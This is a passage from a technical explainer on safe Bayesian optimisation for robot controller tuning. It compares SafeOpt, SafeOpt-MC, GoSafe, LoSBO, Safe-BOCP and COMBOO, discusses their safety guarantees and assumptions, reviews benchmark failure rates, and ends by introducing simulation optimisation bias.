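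| Method | 10 parameters | 6 parameters | 2 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement, high invented penalty for failures | 53% | 65% | 70% |
| Crash model with learned threshold | 78% | 69% | 79% |
| Constrained expected improvement, told the threshold and the values at failures | 93% | 48% | 75% |
| SafeOpt | not run | not run | 100% |

Picking settings at random would score about 50%. The crash model beat the invented penalty on all three functions, but between a fifth and a third of its trials still failed. With six parameters, the constrained version of expected improvement avoided violations no better than chance, even though it had measurements from failed trials. SafeOpt had no failures, but it never left the safe region where it started and missed better scores elsewhere.

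The team also used the crash model on Solo, a light four-legged robot that had to jump as high as possible. Drawing too much current made the voltage drop and the motors shut down, and the robot then landed badly. Over 50 trials, the optimiser tuned four gains and found a jump of 0.78 metres, compared with 0.65 metres from earlier manual tuning. It estimated the current threshold for failure at about 112 amperes, and the best jump drew about 104. The robot failed ten times in one corner of the search space, where some of the gains were high. Solo could withstand these falls, and Marco and his colleagues restrict the method to robots for which failure is "undesired but not catastrophic".

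## What is proved about safety during the trials

Solo could fall ten times and carry on jumping, but the designer of a more fragile robot needs some assurance about every trial. The best-known algorithm that offers one is SafeOpt (Sui et al., 2015), which aims to keep the performance score above a minimum throughout the search. However, a controller can perform well and still be unsafe. For example, an aggressive one may follow its path closely on average while overshooting and demanding more than the motors can deliver. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) therefore extended SafeOpt to limits on other measured quantities. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their version, SafeOpt-MC (for "multiple constraints"), is very unlikely to break a limit in any trial.

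### How SafeOpt-MC chooses a trial

The known safe setting from which the search starts may perform badly, and engineers can often get one from a simulation or from experience. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the objective and to each constrained quantity. For each of them, compute a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ.
2. Find the safe set S, which contains the starting settings S₀ and every setting whose upper bounds stay within the limits λᵢ: S = S₀ ∪ { θ : μᵢ(θ) + βσᵢ(θ) ≤ λᵢ for every constraint i }.
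3. Within S, find the possible maximisers. These are the settings whose upper bound on the objective is at least as high as the best lower bound in S.
4. Within S, find the possible expanders. A setting is an expander if a favourable measurement there would bring some new setting into S. The computer checks this by adding an imaginary measurement at the favourable end of the interval and refitting the model.
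5. Among the maximisers and expanders, run the setting with the widest interval for any quantity.

A larger *confidence multiplier* β makes a search more cautious, whereas a larger κ in the upper confidence bound makes it bolder.

Suppose an engineer is tuning one gain on a walking robot, starting from a value of 1.0, and measures knee force as a fraction of its limit, so the limit is 1.0. With β = 2, the bounds might be as follows:

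| Gain | Speed (m/s) | Knee force | In the safe set | Possible maximiser | Possible expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.45 to 0.85 | yes | no | no |
| 1.0 (start) | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.40 to 0.60 | yes | yes | no |
| 1.2 | 0.26 to 0.42 | 0.30 to 0.90 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.4 | 0.33 to 0.57 | 0.40 to 1.20 | no | – | – |

A gain of 0.8 is safe, but it cannot be the fastest, and a trial there would reveal little about the other gains. A gain of 1.4 may well be the fastest, but its force could reach 1.20. The algorithm tries 1.2 because it has the widest interval among the maximisers and expanders. Suppose the model's errors at 1.2 and 1.4 have a correlation of 0.8 and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the force measured at 1.2 is 0.4, the upper bound at 1.4 falls to 0.95 and 1.4 joins the safe set. If the measured force is 0.6, as predicted, the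 bound falls only to 1.10, and the algorithm needs more trials before it can try 1.4.

Which settings count as safe depends heavily on β. At a gain of 1.2, the predicted force is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.15. With β = 2, the upper bound is 0.6 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.90, which is below the limit of 1, so the setting counts as safe. With β = 3, the bound is 1.05 and the setting does not count as safe. Under the model, which is the same in both cases, the chance that the average force exceeds the limit is about 0.4%. With β = 3, the search would be confined to gains of 0.8 and 1.0 until trials there had reduced the standard deviation at 1.2 to 0.133 or less.

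SafeOpt-MC is much stricter than the rules that multiply by the probability of feasibility. The candidate selected earlier under one of those rules had a predicted force of 87 newtons, with a standard deviation of 10, and the force limit was 100. Its upper bound at β = 2 is 107 newtons, so SafeOpt-MC would not run it.

Early in a search, the widest intervals usually lie at the edge of the safe set, so the algorithm spends most of its first trials expanding that set. Later it alternates between expanding the set and comparing the best candidates. At the end it recommends the safe setting with the highest lower bound on the objective. The interval widths depend on units, so a force in newtons would nearly always have a wider interval than a speed in metres per second. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data, or the widths, to correct for this.

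### The safety theorem

The theorem for this version of the algorithm rests on three assumptions:

- **A safe start.** At least one setting is available at the outset, and all the starting settings really do meet every limit.
- **The right kernel and a known norm limit.** The kernel can represent the objective and every constrained quantity, and together they have an RKHS norm of at most B, a number the engineer supplies.
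- **Well-behaved noise.** Measurement errors average zero and are σₙ-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σₙ. The engineer has to know σₙ too.

If these hold and the algorithm uses the β given below, then with probability at least 1 − δ every constrained quantity stays within its limit in every trial, however many trials there are. This is because, with that β, all the true functions lie between their bounds everywhere and at all times with probability 1 − δ. When they do, any setting whose upper bound is within the limit is safe.

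The *RKHS norm* measures how complicated a function is relative to the kernel. A function in the kernel's space is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps, h(θ) = Σⱼ aⱼ k(θ, θⱼ), and its squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(θᵢ, θⱼ). Abrupt changes make the norm large. If a force is 0.5 above its prior mean at one setting and 0.5 below it at another, the norm must be at least 0.75 when the kernel value between the settings is 0.1, and at least 7.1 when the settings are so close that the kernel value is 0.99. The kernel used for Fox allows only infinitely smooth functions. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher ones. Neither kernel can represent a jump, such as an impact force that appears only once a foot starts to slip.

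The engineer also has to fix the kernel before the first trial, whereas the search on Fox refitted the length-scales as data arrived. Berkenkamp and colleagues kept their kernel fixed because the bounds may no longer contain the true function after refitting.

### What the formula for β charges for

The multiplier in the theorem is

β = B + 4σₙ √( γ + 1 + ln(1/δ) ).

B covers the complexity of the unknown functions, and β equals B when there is no noise. The noise level σₙ scales the rest of β. The *information capacity* γ is the most that the same number of measurements could have revealed about the functions, if taken at the most informative settings. It is the largest possible value of ½ log det(I + K/σₙ²), where K is the kernel table for the measurements. Each trial measures the objective and every constraint, so γ grows faster when there are more constraints. δ is the tolerated probability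 that the bounds ever fail.

Suppose B = 2, σₙ = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05. With a prior variance of 1, five measurements at widely separated settings would bring γ to about 10. Then β is 2 + 0.4 × √14.0, or about 3.5, and the upper bound at a gain of 1.2 is 1.12. The theorem would therefore exclude a setting that is safe both with β = 2 and according to the model's own probabilities. Reducing the allowed failure probability δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises β by only 0.2, while doubling B to be more cautious raises it by 2.

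B is also the hardest number to know. Trials cannot establish it, because a force function with a narrow spike between two tried settings would fit all the data and have a very large norm. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) conclude in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* that SafeOpt has no formal safety guarantee in practice for any fixed choice of B. The probability 1 − δ covers only unlucky noise in the measurements, not the chance that B, σₙ or the kernel is wrong.

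Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that γ can be replaced by the information the trials have actually supplied, which makes β smaller. Most applications instead set β to 2 or 3 by rule of thumb. Stenger and colleagues and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* both warn that this often voids the guarantee. A constant β roughly limits the risk in each trial, not over the whole search. At β = 2, the model gives a setting right at the edge of the safe set a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit. Thirty such trials with independent errors would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation, compared with about 4% at β = 3. If the model is right, real searches should have a lower risk than this, because many of their trials lie well inside the safe set.

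### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only the quantities that the engineer measures and limits. A drone whose only limit is on its distance from a wall can overheat its motors without breaking any constraint.

SafeOpt-MC's guarantee also concerns averages. If the noise is only sensor error, the average is the true force on each run. But if floors and starting positions change the force itself, single runs can still exceed the limit, just as they can under the probability of feasibility. Stenger and colleagues define safe optimisation by the noisy value in each trial, which is a stricter requirement than SafeOpt-MC is proved to meet. An engineer can get closer to meeting it by lowering the limit to allow for this variation.

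The functions must also stay the same from trial to trial. Berkenkamp and colleagues extend the theorem to known outside conditions, called *contexts*, such as battery level or flying speed, but it still does not cover unmeasured wear. The model takes the context as an extra input, so information about one context can carry over to a similar one. The extension works only if every context that occurs has at least one setting that the model already considers safe. Otherwise the search has to stop and ask an expert.

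### The region reachable from the start

A safe search may also miss the best policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues compare SafeOpt-MC with the best that any safe method could hope to do from the same start. Their argument assumes *Lipschitz continuity*, which means that no quantity changes by more than L for each unit of distance between settings. If a search knows each force gᵢ in a set S to within an error ε, it can safely add

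{ θ : for every constraint i, some θ′ in S has gᵢ(θ′) + ε + L‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ λᵢ }.

Repeating this until nothing more can be added gives the *reachable region*. Suppose the force at the start is 0.6, the limit is 1.0, ε is 0.05 and L is 2 per unit of gain. The first step can change the gain by up to 0.175. If the force at the new setting is 0.8, the next step can change the gain by only 0.075. Once the force is within 0.05 of the limit, the search cannot go further in that direction, even if a much faster, safe gait lies beyond a narrow band of dangerous ones.

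The original algorithm also uses L to choose trials. It adds a setting θ to the safe set if, for every constraint, some setting θ′ already in the set has an upper bound that stays within the limit after adding L‖θ − θ′‖. It only lets the bounds tighten from one trial to the next, so the safe set never shrinks. For this version, the theorem guarantees safety and guarantees that the search eventually recommends a setting within ε of the best one in the reachable region. An L that is too small can lead to unsafe trials, and one that is too large slows the search. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) therefore removed L and relied on the Gaussian process alone, as in the five steps above. The safety proof still holds without L, but proving that the search explores the whole reachable region becomes difficult.

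The guarantee of finding the best reachable setting says little about a realistic budget. It applies once the number of trials n satisfies

n / (β²γ) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σₙ²),

where N is the number of reachable settings on a grid. With 100 such settings, ε = 0.1 and noise of 0.1, this requires about two million trials, even if β and γ stayed at 3.5 and 10. The figure is an upper limit and most searches should need far fewer. Berkenkamp and colleagues stopped one of their quadrotor searches after 30 trials, though without using the theorem's β.

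The grid is also a limitation when there are more than a few parameters. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) needs neither the grid nor L. Its method chooses the trial that should reveal the most about which settings are safe or about the best safe score. It too has a proof that, with high probability, the search eventually learns about the safe optimum.

### Crossing into a separate safe region

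SafeOpt treats a trial as something that nobody can interrupt. On many robots, a computer can watch the joint angles and speeds during the run and take over before anything breaks. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, use this to reach safe regions that have no safe path from the start. Their algorithm has three stages:

1. Run SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting position until the safe set stops growing and the best setting in it is clear.
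2. Start trials from other positions and speeds, still using only combinations judged safe. This shows which policies can keep the robot safe from which states, and they become *backup policies*.
3. Try settings from anywhere in the search space. If the robot's state reaches the edge of the region that the backup policies can handle, switch to one of them.

A trial that finishes without an interruption shows that its setting is safe, and the algorithm returns to the first stage to explore around it. A setting whose trial was interrupted might still be safe, so the algorithm may try it again once the backup policies cover more states.

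Under the same assumptions about the kernel, norm and noise, and with the same β, the constraints hold at every moment of every trial with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike SafeOpt's guarantee, this one also requires the computer to observe the robot's full state continuously and switch policies in time. Small changes in the starting state must have limited effects, with a known Lipschitz constant. The policy and the starting state must also determine the whole motion, so the theorem does not cover unexpected pushes. Finding the best policy overall also requires that policy's motion to stay within the states that the algorithm can learn to handle safely. A safe, fast gait that passes through a state with no known backup will always be interrupted, so the algorithm will never classify it as safe.

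Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a rotating arm that has to keep it upright. The global search began after 20 trials of the first stage and 100 of the second. It found a second safe region with a slightly better policy, and the pole never dropped. Constrained expected improvement found a similar policy after 28 trials with ten failures in one run, and after 18 trials with seven failures in another. The team set β to 3 and measured the state only 50 times a second, so the absence of failures is encouraging but does not confirm the theorem. The performance gain was small for the number of extra trials, though its size depends on what lies in the other regions.

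### Replacing the norm limit

Some newer methods try to avoid needing B. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents CoLSafe, which requires only a known Lipschitz constant L, a safe start and the same kind of noise. CoLSafe predicts each quantity from a weighted average of nearby trials instead of a Gaussian process. Its error bound has one term for how much the function could change over that neighbourhood and one for noise, and the noise term shrinks as trials accumulate there. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the search stops after finitely many trials, close to the best setting in its reachable region. An engineer may find L easier to estimate than B, because L is a physical rate of change, measured for example in newtons per unit of gain. But the data show only the steepest change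 seen so far, and the function may change more steeply between the tried settings.

Zhang and colleagues go further and assume nothing about the constrained function. In exchange, their method, Safe-BOCP, allows a chosen share α of the trials to break the limit. It builds on *online conformal prediction*, a technique that widens or narrows a model's intervals according to how often they have recently been wrong. The method keeps a running total e, which rises after a violation and falls after a safe trial:

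e ← e + η (v − a).

Here v is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, η sets the size of the adjustments, and a is a target rate slightly below α. The next trial uses β = Φ⁻¹((1 + e)/2), with e limited to [0, 1]. When e reaches 1, β becomes infinite and only the starting settings remain in the safe set.

Suppose there are 50 trials, α is 30%, η is 2 and e starts at 0. The target a is then about 0.28. At first β is 0, so any setting with a predicted mean within the limit counts as safe. If the first trial breaks the limit, e rises to 1.45 and the next trial must use a starting setting. After that safe trial, e is 0.90 and β is 1.6. A second safe trial lowers β to 0.45, and a third returns it to 0.

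If the measurements have no noise, the share of violations over the whole search is at most α for any function and any kernel, although a poor model makes the search less efficient. With noise, the method also counts a trial as a violation if its measurement is within a set margin of the limit. The share of true violations then stays within α with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the noise is independent between trials and the engineer knows an upper bound on how often large errors occur. For 25 trials, normal noise and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. The engineer can also get the bound on large errors from samples of the noise, but the guarantee is then slightly weaker.

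The proof only works if at least one violation is allowed. With η = 2 and e starting at 0, α times the number of trials must be at least 1.5, so α cannot be below 5% in a search of 30 trials. All violations count equally, whether they exceed the limit by 1% or by a factor of three. The method also assumes that the starting settings stay safe after a failure, which may not be true for a robot with a bent leg. Safe-BOCP is therefore better suited to an arm that can survive a few excessive forces than to a drone that might crash.

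### Safe trials with several objectives

All of these theorems cover a single objective. *Constrained Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization through Optimistic Constraints Estimation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest result for several objectives and introduced the algorithm now called COMBOO. Like ParEGO, COMBOO draws random weights before each trial, but it chooses only among settings whose *lower* bound on each constrained quantity is within the limit. SafeOpt-MC requires the upper bound to be within the limit. A setting with a predicted force of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.15 has bounds of 0.90 and 1.50 at β = 2, so COMBOO may run it even though its predicted chance of meeting the limit is only 9%.

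Li and colleagues analyse two totals over the trials. One is the gap in hypervolume between the true feasible front and the front found so far, and the other is the amount by which trials exceed each limit. They assume that the objectives and constraints are random draws from known Gaussian processes. When the confidence bounds hold, no trial can exceed a limit by more than the width of that constraint's confidence interval, 2βσ, and these widths shrink as the trials add data. If even the optimistic bounds rule out every setting, the algorithm can report that none meets the constraints. This is a guarantee for constrained optimisation, so it does not ensure that any particular trial will be safe.

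There appears to be no theorem that guarantees both safe trials and convergence to the Pareto front of the reachable region. Safety alone would be easy to guarantee, because SafeOpt-MC's safety proof requires only that every trial comes from the safe set. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) makes the same point about its own version of the algorithm. An engineer could therefore compute the safe set as before and use expected hypervolume improvement to choose within it, and the safety guarantee would still hold under the same assumptions. Convergence is harder to guarantee, because expected hypervolume improvement assigns no value to a trial that would not improve the front but would show that new settings are safe to try. The search could therefore stay near its starting point and return a front that omits most of the compromises the robot could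 safely reach.

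## Tests on functions whose true values are known

The theorems on safe search hold only if the engineer supplies the right kernel, noise level and norm bound, or the right Lipschitz constant. The effect of getting one of these wrong is hard to measure on a robot, because noise can make a trial that slightly exceeds a force limit look safe, and the speed of the best safe gait is unknown. On an artificial function, a computer can compare every trial with the true value and search the whole space for the best safe setting. It can also repeat a search 10,000 times, which is enough to measure failure rates below 1%.

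These tests differ in how much information about the true function researchers give the optimiser. In some, they draw a function from a kernel and give the optimiser the same kernel, with the correct length-scales, noise level and norm limit. A sound safety rule should then produce almost no violations, so the test mainly measures how much performance the optimiser loses by following the rule. In others, researchers supply a wrong value or leave the optimiser to infer the value from the trials, as on Fox, which is closer to an engineer's position. Many studies mix the two approaches. For example, Daulton and colleagues supplied the true noise level but not the shape of the functions.

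### How often two standard deviations fail

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn, Kreisköther and Trimpe tested the common practice of setting β to 2. They drew 100 random functions of one parameter, each a weighted sum of simple functions from the kernel's space, and scaled each to an RKHS norm of 10. For every function, they generated 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set and checked whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the predicted mean. On average, part of the function lay outside this range in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets.

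The standard deviation of that count was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 possible with that average. So for at least two thirds of the functions, the bounds must have failed either in fewer than a fifth of the sets or in more than four fifths. An engineer tuning one robot faces one function, so the average is a poor guide to that engineer's risk.

Bounds can fail somewhere without causing an unsafe trial, so the team also ran SafeOpt itself. A single function served as both objective and constraint. The search had to maximise it without trying any setting whose true value fell below a threshold, set 0.2 standard deviations below the function's mean. Each search began at a random point in the safe interval that contained the function's highest value. This made the task easier, because the search never had to cross an unsafe region to reach the best setting. Even so, 3.95% of the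 searches with β = 2 included an unsafe trial. On the worst of the 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 searches did.

### The price of a valid β

The team then ran the same algorithm with a β that satisfies the theory, and called this version Real-β-SafeOpt. Its formula is

β = B + (σₙ/√v) √( ln det(I + K/v) + 2 ln(1/δ) ),

where v is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes. The determinant depends only on the settings already tried, so the computer can evaluate it during the search.

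β is never smaller than the norm limit B, so the correct limit of 10 makes every interval at least five times as wide as β = 2 does. In the earlier example of a walking robot, a gain of 1.2 had a predicted force of 0.6, and the force limit was 1.0. With β = 10, that gain would count as safe only if the standard deviation of the predicted force were 0.04 or less.

The team set δ to 0.01, which allows unsafe trials in at most 1% of searches, and tried three values of B. The last row of the table gives results for LoSBO, their alternative, which does not use B. Final performance is 0% for a setting exactly at the safety threshold and 100% for the best setting.

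| Method | Searches that never got started | Searches with an unsafe trial, average | Searches with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
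| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the correct B, a million searches produced no unsafe trial, although the theorem allows up to 10,000 unsafe searches. Because of this caution, almost a third of the searches never started, and doubling B to be careful raises that share to more than two thirds. Tighter bounds may let more searches start. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) offers one for normally distributed noise, which enlarges the region that a search can treat as safe.

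The theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% for each function. For B = 2.5, the rate on the worst function was over 13 times that limit, although the average across functions was only 0.859%. A tester who looked only at the average would have passed the algorithm.

The team argues that safe optimisation does not allow an engineer to find a workable constant β by experience, because finding out that β = 2 is too small takes an unsafe trial. They therefore regard a search with a rule-of-thumb β as cautious rather than safe, and consider it meaningless to compare its performance with that of Real-β-SafeOpt.

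Even with a correct B, the search can be unsafe if the kernel is wrong. When the team gave Real-β-SafeOpt a length-scale four times too long, 943 of 10,000 searches on the worst function included an unsafe trial. The same error made expected improvement overlook good gaits on Fox. A length-scale five times too short reduced performance rather than safety. The wrong type of kernel with the right length-scale barely affected performance, so the length-scale seems to matter more than the choice between common kernels.

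### LoSBO and the limit on steepness

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. The engineer supplies a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. For a constrained quantity such as force, a trial at θ′ that measures y adds to the safe set every θ for which

y + E + L‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ λ.

The true force at θ′ is at most y + E, and moving to θ can raise it by at most L‖θ − θ′‖, so every trial is certain to be safe if L and E are right. The search still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try, so β affects only how well it explores, and the engineer can change β freely during the search.

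The earlier example of the reachable region had a measured force of 0.6, E = 0.05, L = 2 and a limit of 1.0, which allows a first step in the gain of up to 0.175. If L is really 4, the force after a step of that size could reach 0.65 + 4 × 0.175 = 1.35.

In the tests, LoSBO had no violations, nearly always got started and reached the best final performance. The team computed L by measuring the steepest slope of the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%, and the proof already rules out violations when L and E are correct. The lack of violations is therefore not evidence about engineering practice. The tests of wrong inputs left L correct and changed the kernel and the length-scale, which LoSBO's safety rule does not use. The performance result is more informative, because it suggests that a search can explore well with a small β when safety does not depend on β. However, there is no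 proof that LoSBO will explore the whole reachable region, and the team suspects that it would not on some functions.

Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so the error limit E can only be a value that errors rarely exceed. Even a correct E can cause false alarms, because a setting just inside the safety limit may produce a measurement outside it and prompt an operator to stop the machine. The team therefore set E to twice the true limit on the noise.

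Knowing the Lipschitz constant L is the harder problem. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating an RKHS norm. Trials cannot provide L in advance, because those trials would already have to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, answer that L can come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, but no known method turns engineering knowledge into a bound on the RKHS norm. Their paper presents the 2024 results to control engineers and adds no new experiments, so it does not count as a replication.

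They are right about which number an engineer can sensibly discuss, but L may be very large where it matters. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its error by a factor a at every step. Over 100,000 steps, the error shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 if a = 0.9999 and grows by about the same factor if a = 1.0001. A single L that covers both settings would stop almost any search, while an L taken only from the stable side would be far too small at the boundary.

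In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended LoSBO to several constraints, each with its own L and E. The extended method performed about as well as SafeOpt-MC when they used it to tune the steering of a simulated car. They suggest estimating each L from simulation data or from an analysis of how sensitive the car is to each parameter.

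Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid, which becomes impractical above about three parameters. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by using the shape of the safe set, which is a union of balls around past trials. It maximises the upper confidence bound inside each ball and runs the best setting found. With one parameter, it performed slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Tests on functions of two, six and ten parameters compared it only with random search.

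### Estimating the norm from the trials

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm limit but let the computer estimate it. After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise. Each one is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps, so the computer knows its norm. The algorithm sorts the norms and takes one near the top as B. It may discard the r largest norms as long as

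Σᵢ₌₀ʳ C(m, i) γⁱ (1 − γ)^(m−i) ≤ κ,

where m is the number of random functions, C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and γ is here the tolerated chance that B is too small. The sum is the probability that at most r of the m norms would exceed B if each had a chance γ of doing so. With m = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the algorithm can discard nearly 80 norms. A neural network trained on artificial searches also predicts the norm, and the algorithm uses this prediction only to raise B, never to lower it.

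Under the theorem, with confidence 1 − κ, every trial is safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). The team used γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, which gives about 89%. This is weaker than SafeOpt's 99% guarantee, but SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if the engineer guesses B correctly.

The proof must assume that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues accept that nobody knows the distribution from which a robot's force function is drawn. Their method therefore replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a population of functions. The second guess can at least be updated with data, because the random functions resemble the true one more closely as trials accumulate.

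To test the estimate, the team created 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10. The algorithm underestimated the norm for two of them, well within the permitted 10%. But the test was fairly easy, and a function with a norm of 50 would have been harder. The random functions used in the estimate each had 500 bumps with heights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, which gives a typical norm of √(500/3), or about 13, before any data arrive. That is higher than every norm in the test, so early estimates were likely to be too high.

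They then compared the full algorithm with SafeOpt on a function whose norm was 5. With B, the guess at this norm, fixed at 25, SafeOpt stayed safe but did not find the best setting in the available trials. With B fixed at 1, it ran unsafe trials. The full algorithm avoided both problems, but the comparison used only one function, and both guesses were wrong by a factor of five.

The full algorithm also estimates separate norms in small regions around past trials. A function may change slowly where the robot is stable and quickly where it is unstable, so a local estimate can be much lower than a global one and permit more exploration. Smaller regions also allow a finer grid. The team tested this on six simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained a policy by reinforcement learning and then changed the simulator, for instance by adding wind to a lunar lander. The algorithm adjusted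 between one and eight numbers added to the policy's outputs. It improved the score on every task without a violation, while SafeOpt with a small fixed B repeatedly crashed the lander. The full algorithm also tuned two gains on a real Furuta pendulum over 30 trials, all of them safe.

### Optimism with several objectives

All of these algorithms treat an uncertain setting as dangerous. COMBOO (also called CMOBO), the constrained multi-objective method of Li and colleagues, may instead run such a setting if the lower bound on each constrained quantity is within the limit.

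Among the settings that remain, COMBOO uses random weights to increase the hypervolume. With two objectives, imagine drawing a ray from the reference point in a random direction and measuring how far it travels before leaving the area that the front dominates. The average squared distance over all directions, multiplied by π/4, is exactly the hypervolume. Before each trial, COMBOO draws one direction w, a list of non-negative weights whose squares add up to 1, and maximises

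minᵢ ( max(0, (uᵢ(θ) − rᵢ) / wᵢ) )ᵐ,

where uᵢ is the upper bound on objective i, r is the reference point and m is now the number of objectives. Over many trials, the changing directions push the whole front outwards.

With probability at least 1 − δ, neither the total hypervolume gap over T trials nor the total violation of any constraint grows faster than √(γT ln T), apart from constant factors, where γ is again the information capacity. The averages per trial therefore shrink towards zero for common kernels. For each constraint, the proof gives a total violation of at most

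4β √((T + 2)γ).

This limit is not useful for a search as short as a robot's. With two objectives, two constraints, 1,000 candidate settings and δ = 0.05, the theorem's β is about 6.1 after 30 trials. Even if γ is only 10, the permitted violation averages about 15 prior standard deviations per trial. Reducing that average to half a standard deviation would take roughly 42,000 trials.

The experiments used much less optimism than the theorem requires. The confidence multiplier for the constraints was about 1.4 after 30 trials on the artificial functions, and about 0.5 or 0.6 on a simulation of penicillin production. A multiplier of 1.4 lets COMBOO run a setting with an 8% predicted chance of meeting a limit, while 6.1 would let it run one with less than a one-in-a-billion chance. The smaller values make sense in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

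Under the theorem, the chance that COMBOO wrongly reports that no setting meets the constraints is at most δ. The experiments gave up this guarantee, and as a result random starting points were likely to trigger a false report on one artificial problem, C2-DTLZ2. Li and colleagues therefore gave every method starting points that met the constraints on that problem.

### What optimism and pessimism cost

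Li and colleagues compared COMBOO with NEHVI, ParEGO, random search and MESMOC, the older entropy method, on seven problems with ten runs each: three artificial functions, the penicillin simulation, a disc brake and two collections of molecules. COMBOO generally matched NEHVI and ParEGO on hypervolume while violating the constraints less. NEHVI improved faster on the small artificial functions but lost its lead on the penicillin problem, which has seven parameters, three objectives and three constraints. Li and colleagues report these results only as curves, so the size of COMBOO's advantage is hard to state.

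On a collection of about 900 molecules with three constraints, MESMOC had almost no violations, while COMBOO and the other methods kept accumulating them. But MESMOC fell behind on hypervolume, which Li and colleagues attribute to its more pessimistic treatment of constraints.

Their main measure favours optimism in this trade-off. For each trial, it rescales the remaining hypervolume gap and that trial's violations, adds them together, and keeps the lowest total so far. A search can therefore break a limit in 29 of 30 trials and still get an excellent score if the other trial respects the limits and the front is good by then. This suits constrained optimisation, but for a robot that might break, the total number and size of the violations matter more.

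Neither Li's team nor Fiedler's ran the other's kind of algorithm, so there is no direct comparison of how much each approach loses. When an optimistic search wrongly treats a setting as acceptable, the trial reveals the mistake and improves the model. A pessimistic search that wrongly excludes a setting never tries it, and may never collect the data that would correct the error. The 30% of searches that never got started under a correct β were stuck in this way, although a better safe setting was usually within reach. Optimism is better when a violation wastes only the trial, as when a gripper drops a soft object. Pessimism is better when one violation can end the search, because a robot that stays at a mediocre gait loses less than one that falls and breaks.

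### From a formula to a machine

An unsafe trial does not change an artificial function, but on a robot it can bend a leg, which changes the force function. The failure rates above therefore measure first mistakes fairly well but leave out the damage that one mistake can do to later trials.

The functions are also unusually easy to learn. Most of the safety tests used functions drawn from a kernel, which are about as smooth everywhere as the model assumes, and added noise of the same size at every setting. On a real robot, the force can jump when a foot starts to slip, and on Fox the unsteady gaits were noisier than the reliable ones. Fiedler's main comparisons had only one parameter, so a few trials covered much of the space.

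A rate such as 3.95% does not carry over to robots. It describes the 100 functions that one team sampled, and sampling them differently would give a different rate. On the worst of those functions, β = 2 failed badly even with the correct kernel, but nobody knows how many robots have a force function like it.

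## Policies tuned in simulation and run on real robots

A simulator is closer to a real robot than an artificial function is, because it computes motion from estimates of the robot's masses, friction and motors, and its scores can jump when a peg jams or a foot slips. Simulated trials are quick and harmless, so a search can try thousands of settings that would be dangerous on a real robot, and only the final policy has to respect the limits. The danger comes in the first run on the real robot, when a policy that met a force limit in every simulated trial may exceed it if the simulator's friction estimate is wrong.

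### How an optimiser comes to favour a simulator's errors

An inaccurate simulator scores some settings too high and others too low. Since the optimiser looks for the highest score, it tends to pick a setting whose score is too high. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the *simulation optimisation bias*.

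Let ξ stand for the physical quantities that a simulator needs, such as mass and friction. Nobody knows them exactly, so the definition treats ξ as a random draw from a range of plausible values. If the optimiser tunes θ on n simulators with the values ξ₁ to ξₙ, the bias is

b = E[ max_θ (1/n) Σᵢ J(θ, ξᵢ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ].

The first term is the best simulated score the search can find, averaged over the possible draws. The second is the best average score that any one setting could achieve over all plausible values. The bias is never negative, because the setting that scores best on any group of simulators does at least as well on that group as the setting that is best overall.

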